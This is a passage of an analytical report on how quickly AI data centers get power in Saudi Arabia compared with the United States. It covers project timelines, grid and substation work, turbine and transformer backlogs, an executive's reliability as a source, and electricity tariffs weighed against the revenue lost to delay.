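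Amazon's first Saudi cloud region, a group of linked data centers, has clearer dates. Amazon announced it in March 2024, and Fast Company Middle East reported in August 2026 that it was on track to open in December, 33 months after the announcement. The region can open only when several buildings and a large set of software services are ready, so some buildings may have had electricity much earlier.

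### Oxagon: 18 months before ground work

The best-documented Saudi schedule is for Oxagon, the industrial zone of Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building in its northwest. In February 2025 Neom and the Saudi developer DataVolt signed a deal for a data center campus there. They planned a first phase of 1.5 GW by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*. Construction had begun by 31 August 2026, when Neom announced that Humain would join the project (*HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW*). The companies are now building 100 MW of a first phase that has shrunk to 360 MW. MEED expects those 100 MW in 2028, about a fifteenth of the capacity originally planned for that year.

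DataVolt is more optimistic. In an interview for *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026), its chief executive, Rajit Nanda, gave a 13-month schedule for Oxagon, which would end in October 2027. He said Oxagon would be the fastest-built facility of its kind in the world. Colossus 1 was far quicker, though it used an existing factory building. Abilene, with new buildings and a larger first phase, had computers running after 13 months, so Oxagon would at best equal it.

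The first computers would have power 13 or 14 months after ground work began, but at least 32 months after the deal with DataVolt. The 18 months between the deal and ground work may have gone into raising money and finding customers rather than waiting for the grid. DataVolt was still arranging finance when Martin interviewed Nanda. The campus found its first customer only in October 2026, when the Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Nebius would start using the capacity in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

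DataVolt plans to sell all of the campus's computing abroad. If the first stage opens on time, foreign customers will be able to compare a Saudi site's dates directly with American ones. So far, the main milestone the campus has reached is the start of construction.

### Large agreements without construction dates

The biggest project with a named customer is the 500 MW data center that Elon Musk announced for xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* reported in November 2025. It would be xAI's first major computing site outside the United States. xAI and HUMAIN have only a framework agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*, so they still have to agree on the details. A year later, it is not publicly clear whether construction has begun or where the site will be.

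Together AI, an American company that rents computing power to AI developers, agreed with Humain around the beginning of September 2026 to build a 250 MW data center in Saudi Arabia, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom*. Fast Company Middle East reports that AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 MW with Humain from 2027 and reach 1 GW by 2030, and that Amazon is to make up to 50 MW available with Humain by 2028.

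Adding these figures together could count the same 250 MW twice, because Together AI might use AMD's chips or rent part of a campus that Humain has already announced. Many announced projects also go no further. In a June 2026 assessment of recent projects worldwide, including American ones, MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) described hundreds as stuck before construction and only a small share of those announced in 2025 as highly likely to proceed. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the Gulf's planned data centers as "still almost entirely at the design stage" in October.

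### Al-Saad and the missing substations

Humain's largest project is a 6 GW campus on 24 square kilometers at Al-Saad, which MEED Projects' *Humain* places about 130 kilometers east of Riyadh. It has six plots of 1 GW each, two of them in the first phase. In May 2026 Humain asked contractors to propose how they would build the site's roads, water supply and electrical network, and planned to choose a single team for the work.

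That request shows how much of the grid connection didn't yet exist. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) lists lines at 380, 132 and 33 kilovolts, two substations, and a main supply point rated at 2,000 megavolt-amperes. A megavolt-ampere is roughly a megawatt for a data center, so the supply point could serve at most about 2 GW, which matches the two plots of the first phase. The campus's other 4 GW would need more equipment.

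Humain had picked an infrastructure contractor by 24 September (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). Three weeks later it invited bids for the first 100 MW data center, which could grow to 200 MW (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Work on the building and its connection can therefore proceed at the same time. In May, MEED Projects listed November 2029 as the completion date for the campus, 42 months after the infrastructure tender. The first building could open well before that because it needs only a small part of the network.

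Al-Saad may be one of the five clusters in the communications ministry's catalogue, since one of them has the same area of 24 square kilometers. The catalogue describes such land as "development-ready" and close to power, but Al-Saad evidently still needs a lot of grid construction.

The same catalogue offers investors temporary power, apparently within six months, so that construction can start before the permanent connection is ready. A construction site needs only a small supply for cranes, pumps and offices, so this promise doesn't shorten the wait for computing. The ministry promises the full connection within 27 to 30 months. A developer who applied when the current catalogue came out in August 2026 would reach that deadline between November 2028 and February 2029.

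### What the two loans show

On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loans with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) in total. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the loans follow a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of data centers. One loan, of up to $293 million, will fund chips with an IT load of about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, will fund substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of IT load.

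The sizes of Humain's two loans don't show whether chips or grid connections are scarcer, because chips cost far more per megawatt. The chip loan comes to about $11.7 million per megawatt and the connection loan to about $0.37 million, so the money needed to connect a full gigawatt would finance only 32 MW more chips. Nexithon Technologies infers that the kingdom is short of connections that arrive on time, and that the main constraint will shift from chips to the grid. One could just as easily infer that chips are scarcer, since Humain will have connections for 40 times as many megawatts as the chips it borrowed for.

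A sensible developer would build substations before buying chips even if there were no shortage. Substations take years to build and last for decades. Chips arrive sooner, lose value quickly and improve with each generation, so it is better to buy them late. A cautious lender might also prefer this order, because other customers could use a substation if Humain's plans failed.

The second loan shows that connections for the next gigawatt still need money and construction. The Al-Saad tender is consistent with this, as is Al-Kinani's December article, which names grid connections and high-voltage substations among the main challenges. The loan also shows the state paying for capacity before most of the customers have signed, which is the kind of advance planning Bruch praised. But it doesn't show whether any connection is late. Determining that would require finding a finished Saudi data center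 with chips and no power, or a finished substation with no data center.

Humain has other sources of money, including Saudi Aramco, which recently bought 49 percent of the company in a deal that includes 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) for future investment. Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public and looking for investors in a $2.5 billion data center fund, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Kurt Davis of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the sovereign wealth fund behind Humain wants its companies to rely on it less. A lack of finance could therefore delay some Saudi projects even if electricity is available.

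### The quickest American sites

The best-known example of a fast project is Colossus 1, which xAI built in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. By the company's count, it turned the factory into a working data center in 122 days. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power the site needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The federal Tennessee Valley Authority approved 150 MW of grid power in November 2024, and the first substation delivered it in May 2025, about a year after the project began.

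For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse elsewhere in Memphis in March 2025 and put most of the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Musk announced in January 2026 that the site was running as a 1 GW cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers using satellite images and permits, estimated that the site's cooling equipment could support only about 350 MW at the time. Even 350 MW is remarkable after ten months, and it is much more than Humain plans for its Nvidia cloud by mid-2027.

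These two sites are hard to copy. Both used existing buildings, and xAI treated many turbines as temporary equipment and ran them before it had ordinary air permits, which led to legal challenges. A developer that waits for permits or can't find trailer-mounted turbines won't match these dates.

Abilene is a more typical construction project. The developer Crusoe began work there in June 2024 on buildings that Oracle leases and OpenAI uses. In July 2025, 13 months later, OpenAI announced that it had begun running early workloads. But Lancium, which owns the land, had been planning a large campus at the site since 2021, before OpenAI was involved. The wait was closer to four years if counted from then. Oxagon's time is also much shorter if counted from the start of ground work.

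Grid power can also be quick, and not every large American data center that uses it waits seven years. Amazon announced its New Carlisle campus in Indiana in April 2024, and the AI company Anthropic was using computers there by October 2025. The campus gets its electricity from the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, in the PJM region, where a study alone can take two years. Amazon had probably been talking to the utility well before the announcement, so getting power likely took longer than 18 months.

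### American sites that waited

The wait has been far longer in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia is based. Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a 48 MW data center there. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the building was finished but empty because the city's utility couldn't yet supply it with power. A nearby Stack Infrastructure building of the same size was empty for the same reason. The utility planned to finish upgrading its network in 2028, nine years after Digital Realty's application.

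The building is complete and customer demand is obvious, but electricity isn't available. This is direct evidence of a grid bottleneck, and such evidence is missing for Saudi Arabia. The site needs less than half as much power as the first stage of Oxagon. A small data center can wait longer for power than a huge one if it is in a crowded city with no room for turbines.

On-site generation doesn't guarantee speed either. Project Matador, near Amarillo in Texas, is a proposal for 17 GW of mostly on-site gas, nuclear and solar power, three times the demand of New York City. Its developer, Fermi America, unveiled it in June 2025 and obtained an air permit early in 2026. By April the project had stalled and its chief executive had left, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). Toby Neugebauer, a co-founder of the company, blamed delays in settling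 the cooling systems. Tenants usually design these, and construction can't proceed until they do. So Matador's delay, like the 18 months at Oxagon, comes mainly from tenants and design, and is weak evidence about the American grid.

### Comparing finished sites with unfinished ones

The best-known American sites are mostly ones that succeeded. Colossus, for example, became famous because it was built quickly. A list of well-documented campuses therefore makes American construction look faster than it is, unless it also includes slower projects such as those in Santa Clara.

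Leaving out unfinished projects makes the average build time look too short, even when projects aren't chosen for being well known. Suppose ten data centers start in the same month, and five take 12 months while the other five take 48. After two years, the average for the finished sites is 12 months. The average for all ten is 30 months, but the five slow sites won't be finished and counted for another two years.

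Saudi Arabia has the opposite problem, because Humain is only 19 months old. An AI data center typically takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, according to MEED's June article. At that pace, hardly any site that Humain planned after its launch would be finished today, so the lack of finished large sites is to be expected even if Saudi Arabia builds at the same pace as the rest of the world.

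It is fairer to compare projects of similar age. Of the two American projects in the table that began in 2025, Colossus 2 had power within ten months and Matador stalled. Of the four Saudi sites from that year, Riyadh and Dammam may be partly running, Oxagon is under construction, and the xAI site has no construction date. Judged only by how soon sites first get power, the two countries look closer than the fame of Colossus suggests, but this comparison covers only six sites, and the reports about two of them are unconfirmed. The United States has a much clearer lead in project size.

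The record so far contradicts Bruch for developers who can use turbines or an existing grid connection. Abilene and both Colossus sites started sooner than any large Saudi site is known to have. He may well be right for developers who need a new connection in a crowded part of the American grid, because the Oxagon schedule of 32 to 34 months would easily beat Santa Clara even if it slipped by a year or two.

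### How much is running, and how fast it grows

Sources often put Saudi data center capacity at 467 MW, up from 68 MW in 2021. The summary of Al-Kinani's article dates the 467 MW to "early 2023", which must be a mistake. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026) gives 440 MW for 2025 and 467 MW for the first quarter of 2026, so the earlier date would mean that capacity shrank between 2023 and 2025. Hancock and the ministry's August release also date the 467 MW to the first quarter of 2026.

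The 467 MW figure covers all of the country's more than 60 data centers, including those that store company records or run government websites, so the AI share is smaller. The ministry's catalogue lists existing capacity as "500MW+" on one page and about 470 MW on another. The higher number may include sites that opened in the spring, or it may be rounded up.

Hancock reports that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates US data center capacity at about 50 watts per person, compared with 12 in Saudi Arabia. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to about 17 GW, or 36 times the Saudi total. Siemens Energy's estimate that data centers use 3 to 4 percent of American electricity gives a similar result, an average consumption of roughly 14 to 19 GW. Total capacity must be somewhat higher because few sites run at full power all the time.

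The United States is also adding much more capacity each year. Saudi Arabia added 372 MW in the four years to 2025, or 93 MW a year, and another 27 MW in the first quarter of 2026. In ten months, Colossus 2 alone installed cooling for almost as much capacity as Saudi Arabia had added in those four years. Together with the first phase of Abilene, that makes about 550 MW at two American sites within roughly a year. If data centers reach 10 to 12 percent of American electricity use by 2030, as Siemens Energy thinks possible, the United States will have to add roughly 7 to 11 GW a year. That is a forecast, and many of the projects behind it are still only planned.

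To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, Saudi Arabia would also have to speed up, adding about 530 MW a year from the spring of 2026, more than five times its earlier pace. Hancock reports that Humain aims to build 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, while Arab News gives the company's 2030 target as 3 GW. The government has the same 3 GW target for the whole country, so the newspaper may have confused the two. If Humain reached 1.9 GW, it would account for most of the growth, and the country's total would depend heavily on a few campuses such as Al-Saad.

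None of these totals measures how long a customer waits. The United States adds more because its developers start far more projects and have more customers and money. Its 17 GW include data centers that had power within months and others whose owners waited for years.

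## Who gets turbines and transformers first

Saudi and American buyers order most of their large gas turbines from the same three companies: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. The Saudi state can plan its power plants years ahead, but a plant can't start until its turbines arrive. Planning ahead therefore helps in large part because it gives the kingdom an early place in the manufacturers' schedules.

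### Why a large turbine takes years

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades on a shaft, which turns a generator. In the biggest machines, the exhaust is around 1,500°C or hotter when it reaches the first blades, above the melting point of the metal. The blades survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and escapes through tiny holes, and a ceramic coating protects the surface. Fixed vanes between the rows steer the gas and need similar protection.

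To make such a blade, a foundry forms a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and surrounds it with wax, then with a ceramic shell. It melts out the wax and pours in a nickel alloy under vacuum. The metal has to cool slowly so that it forms aligned crystals or a single crystal, because ordinary metal would stretch in the heat. Workers then dissolve the core, drill the holes, X-ray the blade and scrap it if it is flawed. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply aircraft engine makers. Each turbine needs hundreds of blades and vanes, and a single missing row delays the whole machine. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Bruch said in the October interview that the market's main challenge was delivering on time with every component, including blades and vanes.

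The industry also built its factories for a much smaller market. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told S&P Global that annual demand had passed 100 GW, up from an average of 30 GW a year in the decade before COVID-19. He said customers and money are plentiful, but suppliers at every stage are struggling to keep up. According to *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026), customers worldwide ordered 38 GW in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 150 GW.

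Manufacturers could expand faster, but they remember the end of the American gas boom of the early 2000s, when orders collapsed and factories sat idle. Siemens Energy has the money to expand. In November it announced up to €9 billion of additional share buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal.

### The order books

Some of the queue figures that manufacturers report include only firm orders, while others also count reservations, for which a customer pays a fee to hold a production slot before signing the full contract.

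| Manufacturer | Gas turbines on order, mid-2026 | What the figure includes | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | firm orders and, as the company usually counts, reservations | taking reservations for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | firm orders | three years or more |
| Siemens Energy | 90 to 100 GW, forecast for the end of September | firm orders and reservations | sales extend to 2032 |
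| Mitsubishi | 35 GW | large turbines | up to five years, by Cavada's account of the industry |

GE Vernova's 116 GW figure comes from Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, and Mitsubishi's comes from Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. The best comparison for GE Vernova's figure is Siemens Energy's 90 to 100 GW, so the gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks.

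The delivery dates fit what the factories can produce. GE Vernova planned to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026 and 30 GW by 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). If output rises steadily between those dates, building 116 GW will take its factories until about the end of 2030, which explains why it is now selling turbines for delivery in 2031.

Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW in the quarter to June. At that pace, it would need almost three years to deliver its firm orders, or more than four at the 15 to 16 GW that Penrod gives for the full year. It also took in 15 GW of new orders that quarter, two and a half times what it shipped.

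The queue probably hasn't become shorter since then. Siemens Energy's backlog for all its products rose from €162 billion in June (Siemens Energy, *Earnings release Q3 FY 2026*, 2026) to €164 billion (wallstreetONLINE, *164.000.000.000 Euro an Aufträgen*, 2026). GE Vernova's grew by $20 billion in the third quarter (*GE Vernova*, 2026), although a November headline suggests that its gas turbine orders have slowed a little (Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*).

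These delivery times weaken one way American developers can avoid waiting for the grid, which is to install their own turbines. In the hypothetical example of a site that needs a new line, the grid connection took 58 months. A developer who orders a large turbine today, waits three years for it and needs six months to install and test it has power after 42 months. With a five-year wait, it takes 66 months, which is slower than the grid. The two options take equally long if delivery takes 52 months, well within the range that manufacturers now quote.

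Smaller turbines have a separate schedule. In September, Siemens Energy agreed to supply 119 turbine cores of about 14 MW each for mobile power plants in the United States, some of them at data centers (*Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026)).

### Sold to 2032, with openings before 2030

Bruch said in October that Siemens Energy's turbine sales extend to 2032. Yet in late June its head of investor relations, Tobias Hang, had told investors that the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) adds that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

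The company can't have sold four more years of output in less than four months. Most likely, Hang gave the period in which no slots were free, and Bruch gave the latest year for which the company had sold any turbines. The order book supports this. If Siemens Energy delivers about 20 GW a year, commitments of 90 to 100 GW will keep it busy into 2031, and some customers will have chosen later dates.

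Bruch may instead have meant that every slot up to 2032 was gone. Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026) reports that in May the chief financial officer, Maria Ferraro, described major parts of the business as sold out until 2030 and beyond. In that case, new customers can get an earlier turbine only if the company rearranges its production. Bruch said that shifting output between turbine classes and sizes could free extra slots for some projects.

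When the interviewer asked whether Saudi Arabia could have slots before 2030, he said yes, depending on the class and size of the turbine, the available components and whether suppliers keep their commitments. He also said the company sets aside a share of its capacity for the kingdom in its planning, but he didn't say how large. A Saudi buyer therefore has good access to Siemens Energy but no guaranteed date for a plant it hasn't ordered yet.

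Saudi Arabia's early turbine orders give it an advantage because a turbine ordered today takes at least three years to arrive. The Saudi energy minister has said that the kingdom bought its turbines through 2028. In *Siemens Energy* (Salman, 2026), the company's Middle East director, Hussein Shoukry, similarly says that Saudi Arabia secured much of the company's turbine capacity early, and that the UAE, Oman and others followed. *Speed as Strategy* (Larson, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy and the Egyptian contractor Elsewedy Electric built the 1,179 MW Rabigh plant in 14 months. Nobody could repeat that schedule today without turbines already secured.

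The Saudi lead is less certain after 2028 because Saudi Arabia's neighbors have copied its method. In June alone, Siemens Energy was chosen to supply turbines for Abu Dhabi's 2.6 GW Taweelah C plant (Mishra, 2026, *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*) and confirmed that it would equip two Omani plants with another 2.6 GW. Shoukry thinks capacity has to grow by 50 percent in five years to meet the region's demand.

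### Utilities or data centers?

Shoukry acknowledged that data centers compete for gas turbines but said that 99 percent of demand comes from utilities. According to Oman Observer, Bruch had said three months earlier that data center operators and Middle Eastern customers together accounted for about half of the quarter's gas turbine orders. The two statements conflict only if both refer to the global market.

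Shoukry's 99 percent figure can't apply worldwide, because it would leave data centers at most 1 percent of the quarter's 15 GW, or 150 MW, the size of one large site. Bloomberg reports that Bruch aims to keep data centers at around a quarter of the turbine business, which implies that they already buy far more than 1 percent. A year earlier, American data center operators had placed about 60 percent of 14 GW of orders, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn*. The 99 percent makes sense for Shoukry's own region, where state buyers and utilities order nearly all the power plants.

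Half of the 15 GW is 7.5 GW. If data centers took their quarter of the total, or 3.75 GW, that leaves about as much for Middle Eastern customers. The plants in Abu Dhabi and Oman add up to 5.2 GW. Gas turbines supply roughly two-thirds of a combined-cycle plant's output, so they would account for about 3.5 GW here, close to the 3.75 GW. This is only a rough check, since the company may have booked one of these orders in another fiscal quarter.

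Shoukry's percentage is also based on who signs the contract, and the signer may not be the one using the electricity. As far as is known, Humain gets its power from the grid, so a turbine that serves its computers would count as a utility order. Some American utilities also buy turbines mainly to serve data centers.

Humain doesn't have to find its own turbine, because the Saudi state's power buyer has contracted for plants whose developers hold the turbine slots. An American developer who wants to avoid the grid has to compete for a slot against utilities, other technology companies and Gulf governments.

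American data centers have a strong advantage in that contest because they will pay more. Hang told investors that customers accept a premium for faster delivery, especially for data center projects, because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency". Bruch's limit of about a quarter keeps them from outbidding everyone else at Siemens Energy. It protects the company if the AI boom ends, and it leaves slots for customers such as Saudi Arabia. But the limit doesn't apply to GE Vernova or Mitsubishi, and Siemens Energy could drop it.

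### Transformers: a wait of up to four years

A large power transformer takes months to make. Workers stack thousands of thin sheets of special steel into a core and wind insulated copper around it, partly by hand. They dry the assembly in a vacuum oven, because moisture would ruin the paper insulation, and then fill the tank with oil. Engineers then test the transformer at far more than its normal voltage, including surges that imitate lightning. If it fails, they have to take it apart to find the fault. Each buyer specifies its own voltages, dimensions and electrical properties, so factories can rarely build transformers before they are ordered.

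Tim Holt, a member of Siemens Energy's executive board, called transformers the most sought-after product in the energy world and put the delivery time at up to four years, according to trend. Most of that time is spent waiting for a production slot and for parts. The parts themselves have become valuable. In October GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for the Trench Group, according to Phillips (2026) in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*. Trench makes insulated terminals and other high-voltage components, and Siemens Energy owned it until 2024.

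In the made-up example, the site beside a strong substation had power after 42 months with a transformer that took 24 months to arrive. If the transformer takes four years, the site has to wait 66 months. The site that needs a new line also takes 66 months, because its line is now finished before the transformer arrives, so the better location no longer saves time. If the utility ordered the transformer years ago and has it in storage, the first site needs only 34 months.

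Advance ordering therefore saves 32 months at a well-placed site, more than it did when transformers arrived quickly. A plan like the Saudi one saves more time as the global queue grows. Large American utilities can also order ahead if their regulators accept the cost, and some do.

More companies make transformers than large gas turbines, and several of the transformer makers are in China and South Korea. Saudi Arabia can buy Chinese transformers more freely than American utilities can, because the utilities face tariffs and security concerns about Chinese grid equipment.

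### The factory in Dammam

Siemens Energy's Dammam site employs about 850 people. It started with gas turbines, added compressors for the oil and gas industry and opened a factory for high-voltage switching equipment in 2025. The expansion Bruch was there to discuss costs about $150 million (€140 million), adds 60,000 square meters and should create 130 to 150 jobs. It will produce large transformers for Saudi Arabia and for export, including those for the 380-kilovolt main network. Bruch expects it to be one of the company's main transformer factories worldwide. He gave no figure for its annual output.

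It's not publicly known when Dammam will deliver its first transformer. Holt said that many of the company's expansions in Germany, Austria, Croatia, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia would start operating in 2027, without giving a date for each. If Dammam is among them, its first large transformers could plausibly reach customers in 2028, since new workers have to learn the job and each machine takes months to build and test. That would be too late for the sites Humain is building now but in time for some it wants to finish by 2030. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to increase its worldwide transformer capacity 50 percent by 2030.

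Building transformers in Saudi Arabia avoids shipping them by sea and lets Saudi engineers watch the tests, and Bruch argued that it would also speed up rebuilding after damage. But the Dammam factory will still compete with other transformer factories for steel, copper and components. Local turbine work has a similar limit. Siemens Energy said in 2025 that Dammam would make key components for the Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2 plants, but that work doesn't relieve a shortage of blades from specialist foundries.

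The seven-year framework contract that Holt announced on 30 November may matter more than the building. It covers transformers, other high-voltage components and reactors, which are coils that help control the grid's voltage. Framework contracts usually settle prices and terms in advance, so the buyer can order equipment as needed without a new tender each time, and the factory can plan for those orders.

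The €1.4 billion comes to €200 million a year, enough for 40 large transformers if each cost €5 million (an illustrative price) and all the money went on transformers. The Saudi grid connected 131 transformers in the first half of 2026, though many were probably smaller. The country will therefore still depend heavily on other suppliers. A transformer ordered elsewhere today could arrive as late as December 2030, so the data centers planned for that year need transformers that the grid company has already ordered or can get through contracts like this one.

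### Bruch as a witness

Bruch is one of the best sources on delivery schedules. He also has to be careful with such statements, because investors compare them with the company's results.

Siemens Energy's CEO has a clear commercial interest in Saudi Arabia. The company's 2024 and 2025 turbine contracts there were worth $1.5 billion and $1.6 billion, and both include 25 years of maintenance, so it will need good relations with Saudi plant owners until the 2050s. He gave the interview at a site the company was expanding and said the company was discussing more gas plants in the kingdom. The transformer contract followed seven weeks later. Contracts of that size take months to negotiate, so the talks were probably well under way when he praised the customer.

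Those three contracts total about €4.2 billion, less than 3 percent of the company's current backlog. That share understates the kingdom's importance to the turbine business, because Siemens Energy named the United States and Saudi Arabia as the main sources of demand for its gas division in late 2025.

The United States is a more important market for Siemens Energy than Saudi Arabia. In its release for the quarter to June 2026, the company again named American demand as the main reason for its record orders. In February 2026 it announced that it would invest $1 billion in American factories, more than six times what it is spending in Dammam. If the CEO only wanted to please customers, he would have had good reason not to compare the United States unfavorably with Saudi Arabia, so his claim is somewhat more credible.

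The Siemens Energy CEO's claim that the American grid is slow and the Saudi grid is well planned is weaker evidence than it might be, because both parts of it help his company's sales. Criticizing the American grid doesn't hurt his business there, since Siemens Energy sells equipment both for the grid and for customers who bypass it. His remarks about scarce production slots also encourage customers to order early and pay more.

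His testimony is therefore stronger on equipment than on the other things a data center waits for, such as the grid study. He can say with authority that Saudi Arabia ordered early and can still get some slots before 2030. He also has some influence over the outcome, because his prediction becomes a little more likely to come true if Siemens Energy gives a Saudi plant a 2029 slot that an American developer wanted.

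## What six months and cheaper electricity are worth

Bruch argues that six months matter to a data center and that Saudi power is competitively priced. He based the first argument on the rapid pace of AI development, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. A rough calculation can put a dollar value on both advantages. At the revenues AI companies now expect, six months are worth much more than cheap electricity, but how much more depends on what the owner loses by waiting.

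In his interview on Columbia Energy Exchange, Bruch said Europe would never be able to compete on energy cost with either the Middle East or the United States. He didn't say which of those two was cheaper.

### What a Saudi data center pays

Several regulated Saudi tariffs could apply to a data center. *Bills and Consumption*, a price list from Saudi Electricity Company (now called Saudi Energy), gives these rates for 2026. A riyal has 100 halalas, and a dollar is worth 3.75 riyals.

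| Tariff | Halalas per kilowatt-hour | Dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy consumption, connected to the transmission network | 12 | 32 |
| Cloud computing | 18 | 48 |
| Industrial | 20 | 53 |
| Commercial, above 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month | 32 | 85 |

Data centers seem most likely to pay the cloud computing rate for electricity. The Saudi cabinet approved this rate to encourage cloud companies, according to Gulf Insider's *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing*. But Alshehri and colleagues, who use it in their cost model, noted in December 2025 that the government had not yet decided exactly what data centers would pay.

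A center must also meet the conditions for the discount, which CST, the Saudi communications regulator, lists on its *Request Electrical Tariff* page. The operator needs a cloud computing registration or licence, and electricity must make up more than 20 percent of its operating costs before the discount. The site's average demand over the year must be at least 80 percent of its peak. A center that opens in stages could miss the 80 percent target in its first year, because its peak in December would be far above its average since January.

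Whether a center passes the 20 percent test may depend on whether chip depreciation counts as an operating cost. At the commercial rate, a 100 MW center running at full load would spend about $75 million a year on electricity. If its other operating costs were $100 million a year, electricity would make up 43 percent of the total. Adding $600 million a year in chip depreciation would reduce that share to less than 10 percent. If the center failed the test and paid the commercial rate, it would spend $33 million a year more than at the cloud rate, and its electricity would cost more than the American industrial average.

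Electricity rates will rise on 1 January 2027 for business and industry as well as households, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *21 هللة للكهرباء السكنية وريال للمياه في السعودية من أول يناير* (2026), or "21 halalas for household electricity and a riyal for water in Saudi Arabia from 1 January". The two household rates and the rate for a shop's first 6,000 kilowatt-hours each month will each rise by 3 halalas. If the cloud rate rises by the same amount, it will be $56 per megawatt-hour. Rates had already risen by 2 halalas in May 2025 for businesses that didn't qualify for the heavy consumption tariff, according to Saudi Electricity Company (2025). Alshehri and colleagues argue that the kingdom's cost advantage depends on stable tariffs, and these are two increases in 19 months.

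### Why Saudi solar power at $10 doesn't mean electricity at $10

The press often quotes much lower Saudi prices. Alshehri and colleagues cite the Al-Shuaiba solar project, which generates electricity for $10.40 per megawatt-hour, less than a quarter of the cloud tariff. That is the contract price the state buyer pays the plant's owner for electricity as it leaves the plant. A data center can't buy at that price because it also needs power at night and lines to deliver it.

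A tariff is the price a customer pays for electricity delivered at any hour. A government can set it above or below the full cost of supplying that electricity, which includes generation, batteries, reserve plants, lines and fuel. Contract prices for Saudi gas plants are also a poor guide to the full cost, because the government controls the fuel price.

The price of gas makes a large difference to the cost of electricity. A combined-cycle plant needs about 5.7 million British thermal units (the unit used to price gas) to generate a megawatt-hour. If the state sells gas for $3 per million units less than it could get elsewhere, that megawatt-hour costs $17 less. For a 100 MW data center, the discount is worth $15 million a year. The state funds the discount by giving up revenue, and it can decide to stop.

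### What an American data center pays

American industrial customers paid an average of about $80 per megawatt-hour in 2024, according to federal energy statistics. The average was roughly $60 in Texas and $90 in Virginia, the state with the most data centers. These prices include delivery, as the Saudi tariffs do. They are a rough guide to what a new data center would pay, because large customers often negotiate their own terms and prices have risen since 2024.

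The cost of on-site gas power depends heavily on how long the owner uses the turbines. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a simple-cycle turbine at 38 percent efficiency burns $36 of gas per megawatt-hour, and maintenance might add $10. A 100 MW site with a spare turbine needs 150 MW of equipment, which would cost $225 million at $1,500 per kilowatt. Recovering that sum over 20 years with a 10 percent return adds $30 per megawatt-hour, for a total of $76. If the site connects to the grid after five years and the turbines have no resale value, the equipment adds $68 instead, for a total of $114.

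The next table compares these prices with the Saudi cloud rate of $48, for a center that draws 100 MW all year. The last column assumes revenue of $2 billion a year.

| American supply | Dollars per megawatt-hour | Yearly saving in Saudi Arabia | Days of revenue that equal the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas industrial average | 60 | $11 million | 2 |
| On-site turbines used for 20 years | 76 | $25 million | 4 |
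| National industrial average | 80 | $28 million | 5 |
| Virginia industrial average | 90 | $37 million | 7 |
| On-site turbines used for five years | 114 | $58 million | 11 |

If the cloud tariff rises to $56 in January, each saving shrinks by $7 million, and most of the advantage over Texas disappears.

### Six months of revenue against cheaper electricity

Together AI expects more than $5 billion a year in revenue from the 250 MW data center it plans with Humain. That is about $20 million per megawatt, or $2 billion a year for 100 MW, so a six-month delay would lose $1 billion in revenue. Compared with the American average, the Saudi cloud rate would save a 100 MW data center $28 million a year on electricity (100 MW × 8,760 hours × $32 per MWh). Those savings would take about 36 years to add up to $1 billion.

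By this measure, a year of cheaper electricity would be worth as much as six months of operation only if revenue fell to $0.56 million per megawatt, less than 3 percent of Together AI's forecast.

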